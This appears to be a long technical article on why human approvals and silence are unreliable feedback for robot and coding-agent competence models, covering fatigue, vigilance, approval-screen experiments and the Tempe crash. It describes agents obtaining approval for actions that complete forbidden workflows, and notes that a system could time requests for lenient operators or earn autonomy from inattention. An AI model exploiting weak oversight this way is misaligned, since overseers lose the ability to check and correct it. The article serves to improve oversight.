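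A vendor ran this experiment in support of its own product, which replaces most prompts with an automated classifier that decides whether to block each command. The classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in an artificial environment on somebody else's project, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk. Both facts are reasons to doubt that q0 is 0.86 in ordinary use, but weaker reasons to doubt that it is high, given the sample size and the choice of clearly dangerous commands.

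For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or showing a flaw that could lead to this. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed, though these categories can overlap. For example, a prompt to run a setup script names the script but doesn't show what the code inside it will do. People post reports when something goes wrong, so the figures don't measure how often a review prevents harm.

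An approval prompt can also be accurate and still mislead. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so only someone who knows what happened several steps earlier can see that the request breaks the user's instruction. In the paper's experiment with 80 volunteers, people who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the requests they should have refused.

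Some of this also applies to robots. The prompt "Open door?" doesn't mention the latch, just as a shell command doesn't list its effects on files. Someone who reviews a delivery robot one step at a time can miss that it entered a lift with the wrong parcel, because each step looks fine. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. An operator gives a similar blanket permission by letting the robot add a level to its autonomy profile. An engineer building a training set should count that permission once and should not record the door openings that follow as approvals.

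Other features of the software studies don't transfer. A developer is usually both the user and the supervisor, and wants the task finished. A remote operator with no stake in the parcel may be less eager to approve requests, or less interested in checking them. Developers may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day in the middle of other work, which may or may not resemble an operator's day. The experiments also concern dangerous or forbidden commands, whereas most of a delivery robot's failures are harmless, such as pushing at a door that stays shut. People might be worse at spotting these failures because the requests don't look alarming, or better because they are familiar with doors. The agent studies don't show which is true, so an engineer should measure q0 on the robot's own requests rather than reuse 0.86 or 0.55.

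### Signs in the approval log

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click reflexively, but it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which undermines that inference. If 99% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. A reviewer who approves every safe command and catches only 13.6% of the dangerous ones approves 99.9%. The two rates differ by less than one percentage point, even though the second reviewer misses most of the dangerous commands. A high approval rate could therefore reflect an excellent robot or an inattentive operator, and an engineer cannot tell which without checking outcomes. A low rate is no more conclusive, since an operator who refuses requests at random also has one.

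The clearest sign of rubber-stamping in an approval log is an answer that arrives faster than anyone could read the evidence. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with a conventional prompt and 38.6 seconds with a full log of the agent's earlier steps. Operators who answer in two seconds when shown a full log like that are not reading it. The threshold has to be set for the robot's own screens, though. A person may need less than a second to see that a door has a push plate, so an engineer should time a few people who are checking carefully and compare the operators' times with theirs. Slow answers don't prove that operators are checking carefully, because an operator may have left the request open while doing something else.

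Another sign of rubber-stamping is an approval rate that stays almost flat as the task gets harder, like the rubber-stamper's at doors A and B. To check for this, the engineer needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the operator, such as the type of door or the robot's recorded failures there. The test can raise a false alarm if the robot asks only when it has good reason to expect success, because it has already removed the hard cases and its operator's approval rate should be flat.

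An operator who learns that the robot has just failed at a door should look more closely at the next request there. The careful operator, who approves 62.8% of requests at door B, would approve ten in a row after a known failure about 1% of the time. The rubber-stamper, who approves 95.4%, would do so about 62% of the time. This test works only if the operator knew about the failure. In many systems nobody tells the person who approved the attempt that it failed, and then a run of approvals shows a fault in the system's design.

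For software agents, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also propose measuring whether review time rises with the complexity of the request and whether the reviewer still opens additional information when the stakes go up. They suggest tracking whether reviewers disagree with the agent less over time, but this is harder to interpret because disagreement should decline if the agent is improving. These measures are untested. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people adapt to whatever is measured. For example, an operator who knows that fast answers trigger a complaint can wait ten seconds and then click yes.

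An engineer can use these signs to decide which operators, screens or doors to investigate, but not to calculate q0. Planted test cases can then measure the error.

### Deciding before seeing the robot's recommendation

If an operator defers to the robot after seeing the evidence, one remedy is to collect the operator's judgement first. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this for agents, partly because it records what the person thought before the machine could influence them.

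In the pathology experiment, each expert made an independent estimate two weeks before seeing the AI's. The AI's estimate still had nearly as much weight in the final answers as the expert's own, and it had more weight under time pressure. An earlier judgement therefore doesn't stop people from moving towards the machine's estimate. A judgement made moments before seeing the AI's estimate might hold better, but the experiment did not test that.

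The remedy is more promising for a competence model, because the robot can learn from the answer the operator gives before seeing its proposal and ignore the one given afterward. The screen could show the door and ask "Would a push open this?" before it reveals what the robot proposes. Normally, the operator can infer from an approval request that the robot proposes to go ahead. The extra question adds time to every request, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on automation.

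### Showing the consequences

Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens, with 20 people on each and 12 decisions per person. Half of the requests were harmless and half broke a rule the user had set. One screen showed a short description of the action, and another added the exact details of the command. A third added the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but connected them in a single statement of the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

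| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact command details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence added another 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 3.8 to a gain of 19.7, so this further gain may not be real. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. Half of the requests were violations, a far higher share than an operator would meet at work, which probably kept people alert.

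These screens also took about twice as long to use as the short description, which can cancel their benefit. With the costs from door B, verified autonomy has an expected cost of 9.47 at the short description's error rates, which is worse than the 9 for letting the robot act alone. At the consequence screen's error rates, the expected cost falls to 8.43. But if the cost of asking doubles with the reading time, from 2 to 4, the total rises to 10.43, which is more than the cost of having the operator open the door by hand. A detailed screen makes more sense for rare, high-stakes decisions than for every door.

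To tell the operator what an action will do, a robot would have to predict the result using the outcome model that the operator is supposed to be checking, whereas a coding agent's monitor can trace which file came from which. If the model wrongly predicts that a pull door will open, the screen will read "The door will open", giving the operator a confident false claim to follow. It would be safer to show facts that don't depend on the prediction, such as a close-up of the latch and the results of the last ten attempts at that door.

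### Asking less often

If operators approve without looking because they get too many requests, the obvious remedy is to send fewer. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a temporary state, so the user can review them together at the end and discard them if necessary. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer interactions with the user and matched the usual success rate of 99%. The agent itself noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other 3, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision.

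Anthropic's automated classifier makes most approval decisions for the user. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference. In an earlier test by the company, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real overreaching actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

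Neither result shows that people review the remaining requests more carefully, and a competence model needs that closer review. Fewer requests also mean fewer answers to learn from, and if a classifier selects the requests, the answers no longer represent the robot's ordinary work. A robot also cannot hold its actions in a temporary state and discard them later, because it cannot undo pushing a door into somebody. It can, however, ask one question about a whole route instead of one at each door, much as a coding agent presents a plan.

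### Accountability, second reviewers and training

Managers often respond to careless approval by making someone accountable for it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this in an experiment with pilots and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors. But this finding came from a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. This evidence suggests that requiring a signature for each approval would be easy but would probably change little.

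Removing a reason to approve may work better than penalising mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations drop targets that reward speed and choose reviewers who do not benefit from the approval. Both measures seem sensible for an operator whose bonus depends on deliveries, although they report no trial of either.

A second reviewer is not an independent check either. In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong instructions and to miss events the automation had not announced. The researchers suggest this may be because people make less effort when they share a task, and may treat the computer as another team member.

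In the same crew experiment, training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Similar training might improve operators' answers when a robot asks for approval, while operators supervising the robot continue to miss failures it doesn't announce. An engineer who retrains the operators could reasonably give their new approvals more weight, but would have no similar reason to give more weight to a lack of objections.

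## Accounting for fatigue, workload and changes of operator

The careful and rubber-stamping operators at doors A and B could be the same person at nine in the morning and at four in the afternoon. They could also be two people on different shifts, or one person who used to supervise a single robot and now supervises ten. In each case, the answers change while the robot's ability stays the same. The convergence theorem assumes that the answers don't change in this way, and a feedback profile that averages them doesn't describe either the careful operator or the rubber-stamping one.

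### How a staff rota can hide the difference between two doors

Suppose most deliveries go through door A early in the shift and door B late in the shift, so fresh operators answer 90% of the requests at door A and tired operators answer 90% of those at door B. Fresh operators have the careful operator's error rates, and tired operators have the rubber-stamper's.

| | True success rate | Approval rate, fresh | Approval rate, tired | Share answered by fresh operators | Overall approval rate |
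|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door A | 95% | 93.6% | 98.6% | 90% | 94% |
| Door B | 60% | 62.8% | 95.4% | 10% | 92% |

The overall rate at door B is 0.10 × 0.628 + 0.90 × 0.954 = 0.921, so a real gap of 35 percentage points between the doors appears as a gap of only two. If the timetable were reversed, so that tired operators answered most requests at door A, the overall rates would be 98% and 66%. A manager could make the robot look much worse at door B just by rescheduling the deliveries.

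Fatigue is a confounder here because it is related to both the door and the answer. A longer record would only give the same two averages more precisely. If the engineer separates the answers by the operator's state, the fresh operators' answers show the real difference. Detecting it takes about 25 of these answers per door, but they are so scarce at door B that collecting them would take about 250 requests there. If tired operators answered every request at door B, the engineer could not tell from the approvals alone whether the door or the fatigue caused the high rate.

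### Vigilance over a watch

A false-approval rate that rises from 0.10 to 0.90 in one shift is an extreme case. Psychologists have studied milder versions since the 1940s as the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's detection of occasional targets during a long watch. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews Norman Mackworth's original experiments, in which people watched a clock-like dial for double jumps of the pointer, and the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth found a robust decline after the first half hour. A half-hour break, an interruption by telephone or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

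The decline usually appears within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it occurs in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. It comes earlier in harder tasks. In one task that Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) describe in *Beyond detection rate*, people watch a stream of pictures and respond to those that stay on the screen for 1,120 milliseconds instead of 800, and the decline appears within three minutes.

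Estimates of the size of the vigilance decrement, the fall in detections over time, vary. A 1995 meta-analysis that Klein and Feltmate discuss covered 138 experimental conditions and found an average effect size of 0.71 for the loss of sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other events. An earlier review found no significant loss in most experiments and losses of around 20% in the rest. In *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022), a large-sample experiment, the decrement had a partial eta squared of 0.07, meaning that time on task explained about 7% of the variation not explained by the other factors in the analysis.

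Even a modest decline in the careful operator's sensitivity would matter at door B. In signal-detection terms, a failing attempt is the target and a refusal is a detection. If sensitivity fell by 20% and the operator still refused only 2% of the attempts that would work, q0 would rise from 0.10 to about 0.27 under the standard model. The operator would miss nearly three times as many failures, while the approval rate at door B would rise from 62.8% to about 70%, still far from rubber-stamping.

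Watching for rare events is closer to supervised autonomy than to verified autonomy, where each request prompts the operator to look. But detection may decline even with prompting. In a 1979 experiment by Parasuraman, which Klein and Feltmate describe, people's detections declined over three 15-minute blocks even though they had to give an answer about every sound they heard. They heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute, though, far more than the requests a delivery robot is likely to make in that time.

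Researchers still disagree about the cause, as Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, acknowledge. The main explanations have different effects on the operator's error rates:

| Explanation | Attempts that would fail | Attempts that would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower sensitivity | more approvals (q0 rises) | fewer approvals (q1 falls) |
| Stronger evidence needed before refusing | more approvals (q0 rises) | more approvals (q1 rises) |
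| Lapses, with "yes" as the habitual answer | more approvals (q0 rises) | more approvals (q1 rises) |

Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that the detection rate alone cannot separate the first two explanations. The false alarm rate could, but people in these experiments raise so few false alarms that a further drop is hard to see. The same problem would arise with the careful operator, who wrongly refuses only 2% of good attempts. Klein and Feltmate describe a reanalysis of one large dataset that had seemed to show lower sensitivity. The reanalysis found evidence of lapses instead. Lapses could also explain the tired operator in the door example, because a careful operator who looked at only one request in nine and approved the rest would have a q0 of 0.90 and a q1 of 0.998.

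The share of attempts that fail can also affect how well an operator spots failures. In a 1969 experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of targets from 2% to 36%, and people made more detections and more false alarms when targets were common. Even a fresh operator may therefore catch a smaller proportion of the failures at door A, where only 5% of attempts fail, than at door B.

### More robots for each operator

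The survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) reports that supervising more robots raises an operator's workload and can reduce situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what each robot is doing. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (2016), a series of studies with experts, found that one experienced operator could monitor the health and status of up to 15 unmanned aircraft but manage the missions of no more than three. These limits depend on the automation, the operator's experience and the difficulty of the mission, so they don't establish how many delivery robots one operator can safely supervise.

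Requests can also pile up when an operator's average workload looks comfortable. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help one robot needed on four manipulation tasks and estimated that ten such robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time. At the top of that range, if the robots needed help at independent times, about one request in four would arrive while the operator was busy with another robot. An operator who can see a queue has a reason to answer quickly, so queue length may predict false approvals better than fleet size.

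Cutting the number of requests doesn't necessarily solve the problem. According to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, remote operators of autonomous vehicles may also become less vigilant if they have too little to do.

### A different person on shift

A change of operator can alter the feedback even when nobody is tired. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people the same four pre-recorded runs of a robot exploring simulated tunnels. Each person could step in once per run by giving the robot a point to drive to. The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced users, who gave the robot more time to free itself.

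The novices were about as confident as the experienced users, with average ratings of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10. But the novices' interventions did not significantly change how much of the tunnels the robot explored. In the third scenario, the robot did better alone than with human help in general.

A competence model trained on these overrides would learn that the robot needs help sooner when a novice is on duty, although everyone watched the same runs. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only five experienced users. The reported degrees of freedom also suggest that the analysis treated each person's four runs as independent, which would overstate the result's significance.

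### Inferring the operator's hidden state

One remedy is to estimate the operator's state from the results of their work. *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2022) simulates a drone that must take a good photo at each of four places. Before each step, the system gives control to either the person or the autopilot. An alert person takes a good photo 90% of the time, a tired person 30% and the autopilot 60%. The system cannot see whether the person is alert or tired, so it keeps a running probability of each.

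Suppose the system puts the chance that the person is tired at 30%. The person's expected success rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72, which is better than the autopilot's 0.60. If the person then takes a bad photo, Bayes' rule gives a new chance of tiredness:

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.75

The person's expected success rate falls to 0.45, so the autopilot becomes the better choice for the next photo. A good photo would have lowered the chance that the person was tired to 12.5%. The full system also accounts for the person becoming tired between photos and plans several steps ahead.

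Over 2,000 simulated missions, this approach used less fuel than a model that assumed the person tired after a fixed number of tasks. Costen and colleagues also tested a case where both models predicted tiredness after about seven tasks but the person tired sooner. The fixed model kept giving control to a tired person and used much more fuel. The system that monitored the results detected the bad photos and stayed closer to the best possible performance.

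A second experiment used the computer game Angry Birds, with two programs simulating a skilled and an unskilled human player. The system did better by inferring which one was playing than by using an average of the two, as long as both played reasonably often. When the same one played nearly every game, the average worked about as well.

The drone model does not account for recovery from tiredness. The system also gets no new evidence about the operator once the autopilot takes control. A version for real shifts would need to allow for breaks, which Mackworth found could restore performance.

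At door B, the same method would work much better if the robot recorded whether the door opened. Starting from a 50% chance that the operator is tired, the error rates in the example give these results:

| What the robot observes at door B | New chance that the operator is tired |
|---|---|
| Approval, result not recorded | 60% |
| Approval, door opens | 50% |
| Approval, attempt fails | 90% |
| Refusal | 11% |

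Approvals alone are weak evidence that the operator is tired, because a run of them could equally mean that someone had repaired the latch. Failures after approval are much stronger evidence. These calculations require the door's success rate and the operator's error rates in each state, which the engineer may not know. In the Angry Birds experiment, the researchers obtained the corresponding figures by recording 150 games with each player in a known state. An engineer could do something similar by recording approvals and results at known points in a shift.

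### Conditioning the feedback profile on a recorded state

Mahmud and colleagues instead propose a contextual competence-aware system, in which the feedback profile depends on each operator's state, such as whether the person is busy or has a good connection. They assume that the robot can observe this state. The system also learns how these states change, so it can plan for the operator it is likely to have later in a task.

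Averaging over operators can make a robot miss a valuable destination. In one example, a robot can take an icy route to a destination worth 100 or another route to one worth 10. An expert operator can steer it across the ice, but an apprentice cannot, and each is on duty half the time. A model with a single operator estimates that help on the ice works about half the time, so the robot always goes to the destination worth 10. With the contextual model, it goes to the destination worth 100 whenever the expert is on duty.

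In a drone simulation where the operator could be available, partly available or busy, the contextual system reached 100% level-optimality. The original single-operator model reached only 78% because it averaged over the operator's states.

The delivery simulation has a local operator, who may be busy, and a remote one, whose connection may be unstable. The remote operator's answers have a consistency of 0.8 on a stable connection and 0.7 on an unstable one. When the time of day and the weather stayed fixed, the contextual model and the single-operator model both eventually reached 100%, although the single-operator model learned more slowly. When those conditions varied, the contextual model still reached 100%, while the single-operator model's score fluctuated and fell as low as 70%. The single-operator model also asked for help about twice as often.

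These results support separating answers by operator and context, but the test was favourable because the operators were simulated and the system always knew their state. Mahmud and colleagues mention tiredness as a possible state, but their experiments vary availability, connection and demand, which a computer can log directly. Tiredness is harder to observe. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* cites a system that used eye tracking and task behaviour to classify operators' situation awareness as high or low, with 74% accuracy in a simulated two-robot task. If a robot distinguished fresh from tired operators with that accuracy, and split its requests equally between them, the answers labelled "fresh" at door B would have an approval rate of 71% instead of 63%.

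Level-optimality also depends on the operator rather than on the robot's success. With the earlier costs and an accurate outcome model, the robot should ask a fresh operator at door B but act unsupervised when the operator is tired. A contextual system could therefore score 100% on level-optimality by becoming more autonomous every afternoon, as the operator tires, at a door where it fails four times in ten. A system that predicts operators' states might also learn to make its requests when the operator is likely to be lenient.

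### Sharing one operator among several robots

*Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024) uses bidding to decide which of several robots gets the operator's help. Each robot bids its estimate of how much better it would do with help than alone. The highest bidder gets the help, and the result updates an estimate of the operator's skill that all the robots share.

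A robot that considered only its own task would undervalue what the others could learn from the result. The bids therefore include a bonus for help that would reduce uncertainty about the operator. In a test with two robots, the system performed best when the bonus was weighted moderately. With too little weight the robots learned too little about the operator, and with too much they neglected their tasks.

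Planning for all the robots together, the obvious alternative, quickly becomes too slow as robots are added. With two robots, joint planning took 10.5 minutes per decision, while the bidding system took 2 minutes and performed about as well. With three robots, joint planning took about 193 minutes.

The researchers then simulated four robots crossing a city and compared the bidding system with an earlier method that treats the operator's success rates as known. The average reward was −132 with bidding and −200 with the earlier method (closer to zero is better). Bidding also did better in a second simulation with two to eight robots, although the reward per robot fell as more robots shared the operator. Both simulations hid the operator's true success rates, so the earlier method was running outside the conditions it was designed for.

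A system of this kind would save the operator's attention for door B, where asking a fresh operator gives a loss 1.85 lower than acting unsupervised. At door A, the loss is 3.68 for asking and 2 for acting unsupervised, so a robot there would not bid for the operator's attention. If one robot failed at door B after an approval, all the others would rely less on the operator's answers.

However, the 2024 system learns an operator's skill as a fixed level, so it would not detect fatigue as a change. Costen and colleagues leave changes in performance during a run to future work. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) studied real operators, with 20 people working in pairs, one beside the robot and one at a remote screen. The system updated its estimate of each person's capability from how they handled failures, and used it to decide who should handle the next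 one.

### What to log and which answers to discount

None of these methods can separate the operator's condition from the robot's ability unless the robot stores some information about the operator with each answer. Four items cover most of the problems described here:

| Item to log | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| Time on shift and time since the last break | declining vigilance |
| Queue length and number of robots supervised | hurried answers, or too little to do |
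| Operator, under a pseudonym, and experience with this robot | changes of staff |
| Connection delay and picture quality | answers given without a clear view |

The engineer should discard an answer if the operator could not have seen the relevant evidence, for example because the picture had frozen. An answer from a tired operator still contains some information, so it deserves a lower weight. With the error rates in the door example, about 18 answers from a tired operator carry as much information about the success rate at door B as one from a fresh operator. Giving each tired operator's answer one eighteenth of the weight in the rota example lowers door B's approval rate from 92% to 74%, while the other door's stays at 94%. This makes the difference between the doors clear, but door B's figure is still 14 points too high because weighting reduces the influence of the tired operators'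 answers without correcting them.

The weight given to an approval should be based on measured operator error rates, because people tire at different speeds. Until those measurements exist, the engineer can track approval rates separately for each operator and each part of the shift, and avoid giving the robot more autonomy because of late-shift approvals. A sudden jump in the approval rate at a shift change is a reason to check whether the operators differ before concluding that the robot has improved.

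Any rule for discounting answers should depend on the conditions in which the operator answered, never on the answer itself. If an engineer threw out tired operators' approvals but kept their refusals, the robot would look worse than it is at every door they handled. A new operator's answers should also start in a separate record. The engineer can combine the records later if the new operator's error rates match those of existing staff, but can't separate them if nobody logged who answered.

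## Handling missing answers and badly timed questions

An operator who is tired, busy or out of the room may not answer. The robot must still act at the door, and the competence model must still record something, so an engineer has to decide in advance how to treat silence. This choice matters most under supervised autonomy, where silence is the normal response and the model counts it as evidence of competence.

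### Reasons for silence

| Why nobody responded | Evidence about the robot | Log entry that would reveal the reason |
|---|---|---|
| The operator watched and agreed | as good as the operator's judgement | gaze on the screen or road |
| The operator was looking elsewhere | none | gaze, or activity in another window |
| Nobody was on duty | none | login status |
| The connection dropped | none | time of the last picture received |
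| The operator saw a problem too late to act | evidence of failure | time between the first visible sign and the end of the attempt |

Without the log entries, the competence model receives the same input in all five cases. Treating that input as agreement is wrong in four of them, and when the operator ran out of time, it counts an objection as support.

### Counting "no override" as acceptance

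Suppose the robot at door B works under supervision and the operator has a stop button. The operator is watching 70% of the time and, when watching, can react in time to 60% of failures. The chance of stopping a failing attempt is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so 58% of failures pass without an override. If the operator never stops an attempt that would have worked, the share of attempts without an override is

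0.60 + 0.40 × 0.58 = 0.832

A robot that succeeds 60% of the time therefore appears to succeed 83% of the time. At door A, the same operator makes a 95% success rate look like 98%, so the real 35-point gap between the doors looks like about 15 points.

A single silence is weak evidence of success in this example, raising the chance that the attempt succeeded from 60% to 72% (0.60 / 0.832).

An operator who watches less also makes the robot look better. The override rate at door B is 16.8%, just above the 15% threshold for unsupervised driving in the car simulation. If the door operator watched 62% of the time instead of 70%, the override rate would fall to 14.9%, and the robot would meet that threshold without having improved.

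Discarding the attempts that nobody watched removes only part of the error. Among the watched attempts, 40% of failures are still counted as successes because the operator cannot react in time, and the apparent success rate is 76%. Correcting the remaining error requires an independent record of which attempts failed.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

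| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| about 6 s | the operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | the system first detects the pedestrian, and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 s | the system determines that a collision is imminent, but its design leaves emergency action to the operator |
| about 1 s | the operator looks up |
| 0.02 s | the operator begins to steer left |

Between detection and impact, the system also classified the pedestrian as an unknown object and as a cyclist, and it never predicted her path correctly. The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and had looked away for long periods throughout the trip.

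The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The NTSB was not investigating a competence model, but a model that treated "no override" as acceptance would have counted the operator's silence in the car's favour, even while the software was failing to recognise a person. The operator wasn't looking, so the silence was not evidence of the car's competence.

She could probably have seen the danger. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. In a police re-enactment reported in IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the driver could see an officer standing at the spot from at least 194 metres away, nearly ten seconds of travel at the test car's 45 mph. The officer was easier to see than the real hazard would have been, since the re-enactment's driver approached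 slowly and presumably knew where to look.

The investigators ruled out inexperience and fatigue, so a record of hours on shift would not have flagged the trip, but video from a camera that Uber had pointed at the operator would have. The company could review such recordings afterwards but rarely did, and it had removed the second operator who used to ride in the car. After the crash, it brought back the second operator and began monitoring attention in real time. Real-time monitoring also lets a system exclude an operator's silence from its competence model when the operator was looking elsewhere.

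### Whether to learn anything from silence

Some learning systems ignore silence. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a method in which a person watches a program play a game and presses one key for good moves and another for bad ones. The program learns to predict this feedback and chooses the move it expects to be rated highest. It does not learn when the person presses neither key, because they may have stopped paying attention or may have left, satisfied with the result.

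A robot can safely ignore a trainer's silence when the trainer can press a key for "good". Under supervised autonomy, however, the robot receives only overrides and silence. If it ignored the silence, it would store only negative feedback and could never earn more autonomy.

Silence can also be deliberate. Some dog trainers reward correct behaviour with treats and do nothing after a mistake, so a dog that gets no treat can infer that it did something wrong. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) asked people to teach a virtual dog to chase away rats, using buttons for reward and punishment. They classified each session by whether the trainer gave explicit feedback on more than half of the correct moves and on more than half of the incorrect ones. In their first two studies, 125 of 227 sessions were reward-focused, meaning the trainer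 usually rewarded correct moves and stayed silent after mistakes. In 93, the trainer usually responded to both. Only six were punishment-focused, where silence means approval.

These studies recruited some of their volunteers from dog-training groups, which may explain the preference for rewards. In three later studies with paid online workers, trainers responded to both kinds of move in 446 of 519 sessions. Only four sessions were punishment-focused, an even smaller share than in the earlier studies. Supervised autonomy forces every operator into this punishment-focused pattern, which people seldom chose when they had both reward and punishment buttons.

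The model that Loftin and colleagues built has three numbers: ε, the chance that the trainer misjudges a move, μ+, the chance of staying silent after a move that seems correct, and μ−, the chance of staying silent after one that seems wrong. The probability of silence is then

after a correct move: (1 − ε)·μ+ + ε·μ−

after an incorrect move: ε·μ+ + (1 − ε)·μ−

If ε = 0.1 and a move has a 60% chance of being correct, silence from a reward-focused trainer (μ+ = 0.1, μ− = 0.9) lowers that chance to 25%. Silence from a punishment-focused trainer, with the two values swapped, raises it to 87%. If the values are equal, the chance stays at 60%.

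Loftin and colleagues warn that assuming the wrong strategy can severely degrade learning. One version of their algorithm therefore infers the strategy from moves that explicit feedback has clearly marked as right or wrong. In user studies, their algorithms needed less feedback to learn than methods that treat feedback as a numerical score.

Their model assumes that the trainer saw the move and chose not to respond, and has no separate term for a trainer who wasn't looking. Adding a 30% chance that the trainer wasn't looking to the punishment-focused example lowers the 87% to 75%. Knox and Stone's caution and Loftin and colleagues' use of silence are therefore compatible if the system can detect when somebody is watching. If the operator occasionally pressed a "that was fine" button, the system would get positive feedback that doesn't depend on interpreting silence.

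### Separating availability from accuracy

A robot that asks several people for help needs to track how often each person answers and how often their answers are right. A single helpfulness score combines the two. Someone who answers 40% of questions and is right 95% of the time gives a correct answer to 38% of all questions, and so does someone who answers 95% and is right 40% of the time. But the first person gives a wrong answer to only 2% of all questions, while the second does so for 57%.

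In *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011) describe a robot that travels through an office building and, when it is unsure where it is, asks the person in the nearest office. They give each helper two separate probabilities. Availability, α, is the probability that the person answers at all, and accuracy, η, is the probability that an answer, if given, is correct. The helper tells the robot where it is but doesn't choose or approve its next action.

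The robot learns both numbers while it works. Write b(s) for the robot's current belief that it is at location s, and t for the number of runs so far. After a question, it updates the availability of the helper at every location where it might be:

no answer: α(s) ← (1 − b(s)/t)·α(s)

any answer: α(s) ← (1 − b(s)/t)·α(s) + b(s)/t

The accuracy estimates change only when somebody answers. If the answer is "you are at location s′", the updates are

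for s′: η(s′) ← (1 − b(s′)/t)·η(s′) + b(s′)/t

for every other s: η(s) ← (1 − b(s)/t)·η(s)

Suppose on its tenth run the robot is 80% sure it is outside office 2 and gives office 3 the other 20%. Its availability estimates are 0.70 for office 2 and 0.40 for office 3. They fall to 0.644 and 0.392 if nobody answers, and rise to 0.724 and 0.412 if somebody does. If the answer is "office 2" and both accuracy estimates were 0.50, the accuracy estimate for office 2 rises to 0.54 and the one for office 3 falls to 0.49. In each case, the estimate changes more for the helper the robot is more likely to have asked.

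The robot replans its route only when a statistical test shows, at 95% confidence, that a helper's numbers differ from those in the current plan. It also sometimes takes random actions so that it keeps learning about helpers its current plan avoids.

Rosenthal and colleagues tested the method on a small simulated problem with two helpers who were available 70% and 40% of the time. Over 5,000 runs, the robot's estimates reached 67% and 41%. In another test, where each helper was right only half the time, the robot learned availability and accuracy together, and learned faster about the helper it visited more often. The estimates took 1,000 to 2,000 runs to settle. The robot replanned 30 to 40 times, whereas earlier methods needed a thousand to a million recalculations on problems of similar size.

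The rewards were less impressive:

| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always explore | −0.215 |
| Rosenthal and colleagues' mixture | 3.021 |
| Always follow the current best plan | 4.742 |
| Best possible, with the true numbers known | 5.577 |

The paper concludes that the mixture consistently earned more than either alternative, but its averages contradict this. The researchers still prefer the mixture because a robot that never explores earns very little if it starts with the less available helper.

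Separately, they recorded how often the occupants of 78 real offices were available and planned a route through part of the building. The route was longer than the shortest path but passed more people who were likely to answer.

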